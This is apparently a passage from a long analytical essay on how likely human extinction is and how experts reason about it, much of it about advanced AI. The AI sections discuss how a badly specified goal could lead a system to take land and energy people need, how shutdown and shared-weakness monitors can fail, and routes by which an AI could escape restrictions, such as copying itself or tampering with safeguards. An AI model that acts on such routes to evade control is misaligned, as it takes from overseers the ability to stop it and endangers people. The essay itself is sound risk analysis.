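An AI system in control of the world might cause human extinction while pursuing another goal. People have destroyed many species by clearing forests for farmland, without wanting them to disappear. Similarly, an AI system might use land, water or energy that people needed, or change the air and climate to suit its machines.

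Sienicki and Sienicki describe mathematically how a badly chosen goal could lead to this. Let Π be all the courses of action open to a system, let Π_H be those that people would find acceptable, and let G(π) be the score that the system's goal gives to a course of action π. The goal is defective if

at least one π that maximises G(π) lies outside Π_H.

Suppose the score is the amount of computing power a system provides. A plan that leaves farmland alone scores 100, and a plan that covers it with solar panels and data centres scores 130. An AI that maximises the score would choose the second plan, even if it had no hatred of humans, because the score leaves out the people who need the food.

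The formula does not predict that the system will carry out the plan. A trained system may not pursue the goal its designers gave it, may never discover the highest-scoring plan, or may lack permission to act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki also show that a goal that differs from what people want can still be harmless if both rank the available plans in the same order.

Land, energy and money are useful for many different goals because they give an AI system more options. If a system gains options without giving anything up, the best result it can achieve cannot get worse. But acquiring real resources means giving something up, and people may resist when a system tries to take them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject the idea that every capable system must seek power.

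Waste heat from a large enough machine industry could threaten everyone, as a rough calculation shows. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the planet absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If machines used 600 times as much power as people do now and got it from nuclear fusion, their waste heat would equal 10 per cent of the absorbed sunlight and warm the Earth by about 6°C before climate feedbacks. Starting from humanity's current energy use, an industry growing by 10 per cent a year would reach that size in about 67 years. Another 13 years of growth would take the warming to about 20°C, which could make the planet largely uninhabitable.

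This seems to conflict with the RAND team's conclusion that extinction could not happen by accident. But the team considered three particular technologies and assumed that people would try to stop the damage. Everyone would notice an industry hundreds of times larger than today's, so the side effect would threaten the species only if people had already lost the power to shut the industry down. In that case, a system could cause extinction without having that objective, which is the first of RAND's four capabilities. It would still need control of physical systems and machines that could run without people.

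Even then, a system that ruled the planet could keep a few thousand people alive with very little space and a tiny share of its resources, so even a weak reason to do so might prevent extinction. Whether it would have such a reason depends on what its developers had managed to build into it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods. It also argues that AI capabilities will not stop at the human level. If both claims are right, developers would give control to a system whose goals they could not reliably choose, and people would survive only if those goals happened to be compatible with human survival. MIRI's pessimism depends on how badly current methods would fail and how much a system with the wrong goals would change the planet, not on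 any particular weapon.

### The steps that need separate evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path from a dangerous AI system to extinction into steps and argue that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. They give no probability for any step. The table simplifies their account of a path that runs through a worldwide catastrophe.

| Step | What must be true | State of the evidence |
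|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | The trained system, and not just a simplified model of it, favours dangerous actions | Researchers have studied badly specified goals and failures in unfamiliar conditions |
| Real-world effects | Tools, permissions or human helpers turn its output into action | AI systems already use tools, with varying reliability |
| Worldwide spread | The damage passes between systems faster than people can contain it | Models of linked networks show cascading failures, but not extinction |
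| Failed intervention | Nobody detects and stops the process in time | Researchers can test detection and response in particular settings |
| Death of all survivors | The cause reaches every group and lasts long enough to kill it | No direct evidence |

Not every path includes all these steps. A person who wanted to cause extinction could use a system that followed instructions perfectly, so the system would not need harmful goals of its own. A single action might also do lasting damage even if the system stopped working soon afterwards.

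Sienicki and Sienicki agree that switching computers off is often an effective way to intervene. It works best when operators notice the danger early, know which machines are involved and can stop them without causing greater harm. It works less well when several organisations run parts of the process, when essential services depend on it, or when people have already acted on the system's output, because switching off the original machine cannot undo those actions.

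Several safeguards may also share a weakness. Two automated monitors are not much better than one if they use the same model and make the same mistake. As with isolated groups of survivors, the number of safeguards matters less than whether a single cause could defeat them all.

Researchers can measure how often a monitoring team notices a particular kind of dangerous behaviour in time, and how often it then stops it. They must be careful when using these results to estimate extinction risk, because safeguards can lower the total risk while raising the conditional probability, which is the chance of extinction given that some AI catastrophe occurs. Someone who looked only at the conditional probability would think that such safeguards had made things worse. Suppose there is a 9 per cent chance of a mild AI catastrophe that could not cause extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a severe one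 that would cause extinction in one case out of ten. The total risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, and the conditional probability is 1 per cent. If better safeguards then prevent every mild catastrophe and half the severe ones, the total risk falls to 0.05 per cent, but the conditional probability rises to 10 per cent because only severe catastrophes remain.

The death of the last survivors is the hardest step to study, since nobody can test it directly and recovery from a local power failure reveals little about it. Researchers could still study parts of it safely by estimating how long power stations, data centres and chip factories would run without staff, and how far robots are from being able to repair them. An AI system would have very little time to find people on remote islands if the machines failed within weeks, but the islands would offer much less protection if the machines could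 run and repair themselves for centuries.

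## Why experts struggle to describe a complete extinction scenario

An extinction scenario is complete only if it explains how the last person dies, and very few published accounts of AI or any other threat do. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh surveys the literature on what could kill everyone. He concludes that the risk from natural hazards is extremely low, and he knows of no credible work that describes a plausible route to extinction by a natural pandemic. He considers the risk from human activity much more uncertain, and finds it unclear how plausible it is that nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could cause extinction. He calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several such threats combined. But he thinks the greatest direct risk may come from technologies not yet developed.

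Complete scenarios may be rare because extinction is hard to bring about or because it is hard to study. One way to distinguish these explanations is to ask whether a particular difficulty in describing a scenario would remain if extinction were easy to bring about. If it would, the difficulty comes from how hard extinction is to study.

### The last survivors usually need a second cause of death

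There were once about four billion passenger pigeons, and the last known one died in 1914. Hunting and deforestation killed most of them in less than a century. The birds relied on huge flocks to protect them from predators and to find food and breeding sites, so the small flocks that remained were much more vulnerable. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer* (Artzy-Randrup, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) uses cases like this as a model for eliminating tumours. It calls the initial collapse a "first strike" and whatever finishes off the remnant a "second strike". The second strike nearly always differs from the first, and would often have done little harm while the population was large.

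In *Synergies among extinction drivers under global change*, Brook, Sodhi and Bradshaw (2008) similarly concluded from two decades of research on extinctions that the process that starts a species' decline is often not the one that finally drives it extinct. One exception is the Caribbean monk seal, which a single threat apparently wiped out, according to *Generalized Drivers in the Mammalian Endangerment Process*.

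A campaign against feral goats in the Galápagos Islands shows why a method that kills most of a population may not kill the rest. Sharpshooters in trucks and helicopters killed about 90 per cent of some 250,000 goats, but the survivors learned to hide in the forest when they heard a helicopter coming. The hunters then released sterilised females with radio transmitters, which joined the hidden groups and revealed their locations. The goats lived on only three islands, and the hunters, unlike a volcano or a virus, could deliberately change their methods.

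In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg treat the death of the last survivors as a separate stage, which they call the endgame. A catastrophe could reach everyone directly if it were present everywhere people might live, if people carried it with them, or if someone hunted them down. It could also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the survivors' environment or removing an ability they needed to survive in the long run. Anyone who describes extinction through a war or an epidemic that kills billions still has to explain how one of these things would happen. RAND's team faced this problem with isolated communities in its pathogen scenario.

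This difficulty comes from the world, because people who have survived a hazard once may also survive more of it.

Authors who try to write a complete scenario have therefore had to add further disasters. *Are we doomed?* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) introduced a special issue of the journal *Futures* that included several such scenarios. In one, *A Singular Chain of Events*, most people die within a few years. Civilisation and technology then decline, and more people die. Eventually the survivors cannot cope with changes in the global environment, and the last person suffocates by the year 3000.

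The scenario in Carpenter and Bishop's *The seventh mass extinction* (2009) ends much sooner, running from 2010 to about 2080. It combines global warming, the release of several engineered organisms and finally an impact from space that brings on an ice age. The impact makes the story more complete but also much less likely. If impacts large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen once every 15 million years, the chance of one in any 70-year period is about 1 in 200,000.

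*Gaia bites back* (Jones, 2009) describes a scenario that requires fewer separate disasters. Warming accelerates until the planet settles at a temperature below the boiling point of water but above what people can tolerate. Such heat can kill everyone because it reaches everywhere, but the scenario requires far more warming than climate scientists expect.

### Specialists stop at mass death or collapse

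In Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, François Diaz-Maurin of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* says that an all-out nuclear war could easily destroy humanity. He estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly. His account ends with the resulting famine, which about three billion people might survive.

In the same article, Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at Johns Hopkins University, also stops short of describing extinction, because he expects some people to be resilient to any infectious disease and survive it. He is drawing a conclusion about what would happen, whereas Diaz-Maurin's account is unfinished.

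Many accounts of extinction are unfinished because researchers study the hazard they know. Someone who models smoke in the atmosphere has no special knowledge of how a fishing village would manage ten years later. That depends on farming, disease, family size and whether neighbours fight. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes two pandemic scenarios by Gopal and colleagues that stop at the collapse of civilisation. He also cites a major review of how much society depends on nature, which gives reason to expect great harm from nature's decline but outlines no direct path to extinction.

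Researchers may also avoid the worst cases. Luke Kemp, who led the paper *Climate Endgame*, says that many studies examine warming of 2 or 3°C above pre-industrial levels, but very few examine 5 or 6°C. He thinks this is partly because the effects are hard to predict and partly because politicians pressure climate scientists not to seem alarmist.

These research habits would leave the same gap in the literature even if extinction were easy to achieve. They are also understandable, because a government can see that it should prevent a nuclear war without knowing what would happen to the last survivors.

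### There is no comparable extinction to learn from

Ó hÉigeartaigh says that researchers must "fumble in the dark" because humans differ so much from other species that there is no similar extinction to draw on.

Even for animals, good records of the final stage are rare. Brook and colleagues describe a database by Fagan and Holmes of vertebrate species whose final extinction people had witnessed through monitoring. It contained ten: two mammals, five birds, two reptiles and a fish. The populations shrank faster as the end approached, and the time to extinction, T, rose with the logarithm of the population size, N:

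T ∝ ln N.

If humans followed the same rule, a population of 8.2 billion would last only about two and a half times as long as a population of 8,200, because the natural logarithms of those numbers are about 22.8 and 9.0. There is no good reason to trust this result, because all ten species were already dying out and none had a population of billions spread across every continent.

In an experiment that Brook and colleagues cite, researchers followed 281 populations of water fleas until they died out, and some lasted longer than theory predicted. Since theory can be wrong even when researchers can observe hundreds of extinctions, it is unlikely to be precise about human extinction, which can happen only once.

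The lack of a precedent for human extinction limits what anyone can know about it, but doesn't make it harder to cause. That limit would exist even if extinction were easy, because nobody would be around to study the first case.

### Interacting hazards are hard to model

Kemp argues that researchers should not expect a single hazard to cause human extinction. He says that past mass extinctions and societal collapses never had just one cause, and that to have a single event kill everyone, "you have to write sci-fi". He expects several disasters to combine instead. In Scientific American's example, rising seas and failing harvests lead to a botched attempt to engineer the climate, while nuclear-armed countries compete for scarce resources and yellow fever mosquitoes spread as far north as Canada.

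Kemp thinks it is easy to see how humanity could disappear under so many pressures. But the example also doesn't explain how the last survivors would die. It adds more causes of death without showing which would reach people on a remote island or a group with several years of food.

Kemp does not mean his remark about science fiction to be reassuring. Tangermann's *Expert Says Collapse of Human Civilization Looks Like the Most Likely Scenario* reports on Kemp's study of more than 400 societies that collapsed over 5,000 years, from which he concluded that "self-termination is most likely". However, that forecast concerns the collapse of civilisation, not extinction.

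One disaster can weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced many flights to divert, and the resulting congestion prevented the planes from using separate routes to taxi and take off.

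Risks that do not interact are fairly easy to add up. In the model in *Impact of multiple small and persistent threats on extinction risk*, ten threats that each carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction give a total risk of 9.7 per cent. This is close to the figure for independent threats, which is about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99^10).

Interactions between threats make the problem much larger, since ten threats form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. The order can matter too. A pandemic that followed a nuclear war would strike people who had lost their hospitals, while one that came first would leave fewer people in the cities the war then hit. Researchers would need to know how each disaster changes the damage from the next, and most combinations have no global precedent.

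Experts therefore struggle to describe a complete extinction scenario for two reasons. People may in fact survive any one disaster because they are numerous and widely scattered. Experts also do not know enough to calculate reliably what several disasters would do together. Ó hÉigeartaigh recognises both difficulties. He thinks catastrophes could realistically trigger or follow one another, but that such scenarios are so complex that it is hard to say how likely they are.

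### Nobody can specify future technologies

Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that technologies not yet developed could cause human extinction, because some of the most destructive technologies are recent and science continues to advance. But experts cannot say what such a technology would do or what defences people would have against it. In an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Nick Bostrom warned that some new risks may be as unforeseeable now as the hydrogen bomb was in 1905.

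Some writers don't specify the technology that their scenario relies on. One narrative in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction scenarios 2075 videos and narratives* depends on a devastating blast from an "X factor" connected with a new energy technology. The writer is honest about what they don't know, but without more detail, readers can't check whether the blast would have the effects the story requires.

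Advanced AI raises a similar problem, even though researchers can already study its predecessors. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) considered the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a sufficiently powerful AI system pursued it to the extreme. They took no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but asked what a mathematical model would have to include to be useful for testing one common argument for it.

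They explain their approach with the example of a rocket aimed at the Moon. Suppose a critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for checking this objection, however accurate it is otherwise, but a very crude model that includes the movement might be useful.

The requirements are much harder to meet for extinction by AI. The model must represent people as part of an environment that the AI system can take apart, because labelling one of the system's actions "harm" would assume the answer. It must also include a possible outcome that represents extinction, and at least one realistic way for the system to get around its restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, interfering with physical safeguards or exploiting something its designers did not know about.

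Finally, the model should be at least a rough attempt to represent the real situation, yet simple enough for experts to work out the system's best strategy and prove their result. Experts can solve toy problems, but these usually leave out the features that matter, and nobody can calculate the best strategy in the real world, which has all of them. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the process behind the risk might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

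Experiments cannot easily settle the question. Nobody should test whether a system would kill everyone unless they are already confident that it would not, and even indirect tests may require building a powerful system. All these obstacles come from studying the question, so a dangerous technology would be just as hard to describe in advance as a harmless one.

### Researchers withhold some details

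Some researchers could describe a scenario in more detail than they are willing to publish. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately keep their analysis of AI risk "non-operational", so they discuss how harm might spread and safeguards might fail but give no methods for causing harm. Such restraint can be valuable because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain, limiting access to dangerous information may prevent many kinds of attack at once, whatever their targets.

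The problem is most serious for engineered pathogens. Even an argument that extinction would be difficult can create an information hazard, because an attacker could use a detailed list of obstacles to learn which problems to solve. Specialists may therefore disagree with a published argument without saying why, or may say nothing.

A sceptic can publicly name an obstacle to extinction, but a specialist who thinks there is a way round it may be unable to reply. Readers then can't tell that specialist from one who has no answer. Thorstad met this problem when he asked for a detailed account of extinction by disease.

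Secrecy limits the inquiry far more for some hazards than for others. There is no need for secrecy about how people would die in the cold and darkness after an asteroid impact, yet RAND's 2024 assessment doesn't explain how the last survivors would die in that case either.

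## What a failed search for scenarios shows

When competent people look for a feasible route to human extinction and do not find one, the probability that such a route exists should fall. How far it should fall depends on how likely they were to find a route if there was one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability before the search that a feasible route exists, and let d be the chance that the search would find it. If the searchers never mistake a useless route for a feasible one, the probability after a failed search is

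p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Someone who starts at 10 per cent and thinks the search had a 60 per cent chance of finding a route should move to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4.3 per cent. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the answer is about 9.1 per cent, hardly lower than before. A sceptic and a worried researcher can therefore agree about everything the searchers did and still draw different conclusions, because they disagree about how good the search was.

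The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 50 per cent would still be at about 29 per cent after the better search. The 4.3 per cent is the probability that a feasible route to extinction exists, and extinction would also require somebody or something to take it. If a feasible route had a 1 per cent chance of being taken this century, the risk of extinction would be about 1 in 2,350.

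Secrecy makes a public search less informative. If researchers had a 60 per cent chance of finding a route to extinction if one exists, but would publish it only half the time, their silence would lower the probability that one exists from 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent. A second, independent search can help a good deal. If two independent searches each had a 60 per cent chance of finding a route and both failed, the probability would fall to 1.7 per cent. But a second team that read the same papers and made the same assumptions would probably miss the same routes, so its failure would add very little evidence.

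A search is also more likely to find a route to extinction through some hazards than through others. RAND's search covered three technologies and came close to finding a route through the most potent warming gases, but it could hardly have found one that depends on something nobody has invented. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a route exists through a known hazard, a 5 per cent chance that one exists through a future technology, and no chance of both. Suppose also that a search would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a known route if there were one, and no chance of finding a future one. If the search fails, the probability of a known route drops to 0.5 per cent, while that of a future route rises slightly, to 5.2 per cent.

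El Louadi uses this kind of reasoning against predictions of disaster from AI in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself to become more and more intelligent. El Louadi argues that nobody had seen this happen in sixty years, and that its absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism". He is right that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. But the process cannot start until a machine is good at designing machines, so both believers and sceptics would have expected to see nothing for most of those sixty years. Only evidence from the last few years could favour one view over the other, and El Louadi's evidence stops in November 2025.

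### Rutherford's moonshine

People who distrust expert imagination often cite Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that breaking up atoms was a very poor way to produce energy. According to *The Times* (reproduced by Today in Science History), he said that anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later, and in 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

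The remark was more reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists used a new accelerator to fire protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, and the machine used far more energy than the atoms released, so he was right that nobody could run a power station that way. The historian John Jenkin and others think he understood the larger possibilities well. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as fearing that people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. Newspapers also made his judgement sound firmer than it was. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), printed in New Zealand two days after the speech, reported that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic power to be moonshine, when they had only shown that one method was inefficient.

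Rutherford didn't know of a different method. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that reading about the speech set him thinking, and that autumn he had the idea of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that cause more reactions. He didn't know which element would work, and chemists in Berlin didn't split uranium until the end of 1938. So in 1933 the world's leading expert could assess the known routes to atomic energy but had very little chance of describing the one that worked.

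This is a good reason to give d a low value when the route might depend on an undiscovered fact about nature, but not a reason to raise p. If a search had no chance of success, its failure should leave someone who started at 10 per cent still at 10 per cent, and they still need a reason for that figure. Physicists in 1933 had a reason, because they already knew from radioactivity that atoms contained enormous amounts of energy. Someone who expects an unknown technology to make extinction possible needs comparable evidence.

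Rutherford's case is also famous because he was wrong. Scientists have correctly dismissed many perpetual motion machines, but people rarely retell those cases. To find out how often experts wrongly call something impossible, a researcher would have to count the correct dismissals too.

### Predicting a defeat without predicting the moves

Some people who give high estimates say that they should not be expected to describe the route to extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use the chess program Stockfish to explain why in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who could predict Stockfish's moves would have to play as well as Stockfish does, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. They think that as an AI system acting in the world becomes more capable,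 its actions likewise become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

In the terms used above, they argue that d is close to zero. If a weak player can't see how Stockfish could win from a position, that is almost no evidence that Stockfish can't. That part of the argument is sound if the system is much more capable than the people looking for its plan.

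The confidence that Stockfish will win comes from somewhere else, namely a very large number of past games. Chess players have Elo ratings, which turn those results into predictions. A player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400)).

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blog post by titotal, gives Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, a rating of 2853 and the chess engine Stockfish 14 an estimated 3549. Those ratings imply an expected score of about 1.8 per cent for Carlsen. As titotal warns, such figures are crude when the gap is large, but anyone can check them by arranging more games. There is no such rating for humanity against a superintelligent machine, because there are no past contests between them from which to calculate one.

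Chess players also start with equal forces. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates the effect of removing that equality. AlphaZero, another superhuman chess program, has a rating of about 3500, and a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Playing without its queen should therefore cut AlphaZero's strength to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. This is an extrapolation from ratings, not the result of a match, and a program designed to play with fewer pieces might do much better. Even so, an AI system would begin without an army, factories or legal authority, and superior ability would have to make up for that. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the system could acquire these things before anyone recognised it as an opponent. That may be true, but it is a claim about which moves the system could make.

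Chance also matters. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish, although it was the stronger program. A reader of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* on the discussion site LessWrong argued that luck would count for much more outside chess. Someone far cleverer than a meteorologist could hardly do better at predicting the weather a year from now, so a great advantage in intelligence might not decide a single contest for control of the world. The weather comparison is a little unfair, since a system pursuing a goal can respond to surprises as they come and doesn't have to predict everything at the start.

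The more serious difficulty is that losing to a superintelligent system need not mean extinction. In chess, the rules define defeat, and everyone knows that Stockfish is designed to defeat its opponent. The analogy supports only the conclusion that a superintelligent system would achieve its goals. Whether achieving them would kill every human depends on what those goals are, which needs a separate argument. A chess player can also win with most of the opponent's pieces still on the board. If the analogy works, it supports a prediction that humanity would lose control much better than a prediction that nobody would survive.

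### How detail inflates belief

A vivid scenario can create the opposite problem, by making people think an event more probable than it is. The basic rule is that two things cannot both happen more often than one of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every detail added to a story therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

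To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Fifty-seven per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 per cent made the mistake on a similar test. Expertise in the subject itself gave less protection. Doctors made the same kind of mistake 91 per cent of the time when judging which symptoms a patient would have.

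The experiments on forecasting are closest to the debate about extinction. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for any flood and 3.1 per cent for a flood caused by the earthquake. They also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Those asked about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union put the probability at 0.14 per cent on average. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break put it at 0.47 per cent.

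A reader may be making this mistake when convinced by a long account of extinction, such as one in which an AI system hires unwitting helpers, builds factories and finally releases a gas. The account will feel more believable than the bare statement that AI might somehow kill everyone, but it has to be less probable. Sceptics who refuse to take the general claim seriously until someone supplies the details are therefore asking for a more persuasive claim that is less likely to be true.

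However, the forecasting experiments don't show which of the two estimates was wrong. The analysts who considered only a diplomatic break may have underestimated its probability because they didn't think of an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and help show that something is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because people who do so tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that could happen in many individually unlikely ways. Human extinction may well be such an outcome.

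Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler later built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). On this account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against an alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that a description brings to mind. Splitting a description into parts usually raises its total support. For example, one group put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58 per cent. Other people judged cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73 per cent.

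Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern among doctors. They gave 59 doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of two named illnesses and of "none of the above", and gave the latter 50 per cent on average. The others saw three more illnesses on the list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent. In a second experiment, four groups of doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of a different one of the four possible outcomes for a patient with a heart attack, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The averages added up to 164 per cent. When there were only two possibilities, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, estimates by separate groups of medical students added up to 99 per cent, which suggests that the excess was not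 simply because people overrate whatever they are asked about.

A survey with separate questions about extinction from AI, engineered disease, nuclear war and other causes will therefore tend to produce a higher total than one with a single question about extinction. Likewise, someone who lists submarines, Antarctic stations, remote islands and uncontacted peoples will make survival seem more probable than someone who says "a few people might live through it". A list can improve a judgement when it reminds people of something they had forgotten, but it can also simply draw their attention to the items on it. In the heart attack case, every group rated its own outcome as more likely than its frequency in the medical literature. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For extinction, that would mean describing how people might survive in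 as much detail as how they might die.

### Long chains of conditions

Sceptics often break an extinction scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 per cent, even though each step is likely. But if there are five independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.107)^5 ≈ 0.43.

Real routes are rarely independent. If all five routes share their first five steps, such as building a very capable AI system, the total probability falls to about 28 per cent. The result depends as much on how the routes overlap as on the probability of each step.

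Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid multiplying long chains of probabilities because it is so misleading. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which made about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but the chance on prediction markets was 75 per cent.

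Yudkowsky sees several errors in this style of reasoning. People should estimate the probability of each step as if all the earlier steps had happened, but they find it hard to imagine how different the world would then be. A candidate who has won the early primaries, for example, is probably much stronger than he once looked. People also treat steps as necessary when the same result could come about another way. And they avoid extreme figures, so a motivated sceptic can push any probability towards zero by adding more steps. In a chain of ten steps, a probability of 90 per cent for each gives 35 per cent overall, while 95 per cent gives 60 and 99 per cent gives 90.

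Psychology Today's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* divides Yudkowsky and Soares's case into five steps and finds the fourth, that superintelligent computers would want a world without people, the least plausible. Four chatbots agreed, which is very weak evidence. But extinction doesn't require that step, because industry run by machines could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, so doubting it is a good argument against only one route to extinction.

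The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky called jefftk's use of it "absolutely ridiculous". He had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death, would one day allow doctors to revive them. He replied that each of his figures assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic. He accepted that people struggle to imagine the later steps and took this as a reason to trust such estimates less, but he thought that guessing the final answer directly was worse. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete each step of a purchase, and he said that this gives much better results than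 a single overall guess.

His example is fair, but businesses can count their customers and correct their figures, which nobody can do for extinction. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post that uses AI takeover as its example, argues that the method systematically gives answers that are too low, though its writer was only 75 per cent confident of being largely right. Nobody in the exchange had a large collection of past forecasts that could settle the question, and jefftk ended by asking readers for more examples.

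The same errors can produce estimates that are too high. If someone lists 20 independent routes to extinction and feels unable to give any of them less than 2 per cent, the total comes to at least 33 per cent. A pessimist might say that humanity must solve 24 separate safety problems, and that a 95 per cent chance of solving each gives only a 29 per cent chance of survival. If one good method would solve most of them, that figure is far too low. Multiplication is valid in all these cases. The mistakes are in the figures for the steps and in the claim that every step is necessary.

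### Who has to prove what

If neither a failed search nor a detailed story settles the question, people may try to settle it by deciding who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad puts that burden on whoever claims that a hazard could kill everyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a more sweeping argument by the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and that nobody can test or refute the claim that AI will destroy humanity. He also finds it contradictory to imagine a machine that can destroy the world yet is so limited that a software bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.

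The charge of contradiction is weak, since a system can be very good at pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly. The demand for strong evidence is more reasonable, because by Bayes' rule a claim that starts with a low probability needs strong evidence to become likely. But people disagree about whether extinction from a new technology should start that low. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that sceptics who show that one route is blocked still have to examine the alternatives before calling the total risk low.

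Deciding what to do is a separate problem, and it may need much less proof. People buy smoke alarms without believing that their house will burn down. In the simplest version of this reasoning, a precaution is worth taking if

reduction in probability × loss prevented > cost.

A measure that halved a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would save an expected 410,000 lives from today's population alone. A person could be 99.99 per cent sure that extinction will not happen and still support the measure. For the same reason, it may not matter for policy whether a failed search leaves a probability of 4.3 or 9.1 per cent, because many precautions worth taking at the higher figure are also worth taking at the lower one.

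*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a version of this view from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein is a known critic of the precautionary principle, but he accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can give it a probability. Another legal scholar, John McGinnis, disagrees about AI, arguing that regulation would delay benefits that are certain in order to prevent a disaster that experts don't agree is possible. His objection is strongest against measures that would delay those benefits substantially, such as a long halt to AI development, and much weaker against measures that would delay them little, such as requiring companies to report accidents.

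Precaution still needs some evidence, because anyone can invent a threat and claim that it might kill everyone, but the evidence need not be a complete scenario. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Alex Flint's argument that caution is prudent because highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, and companies are deploying AI for profit without coordinating. These general premises can justify taking the danger seriously even if nobody knows how the last person would die. They do not show how much caution is warranted, or whether extinction is more likely than some lesser disaster.

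*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges how plausible a risk is by the quality of the evidence and whether that evidence supports or counts against it. Where the evidence is weak, the paper recommends policies that would produce more, such as independent risk assessments and incident reports. These policies would also make a later failure to find danger more informative, because investigators would have had a better chance of finding it.

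## How judgements of plausibility become probability estimates

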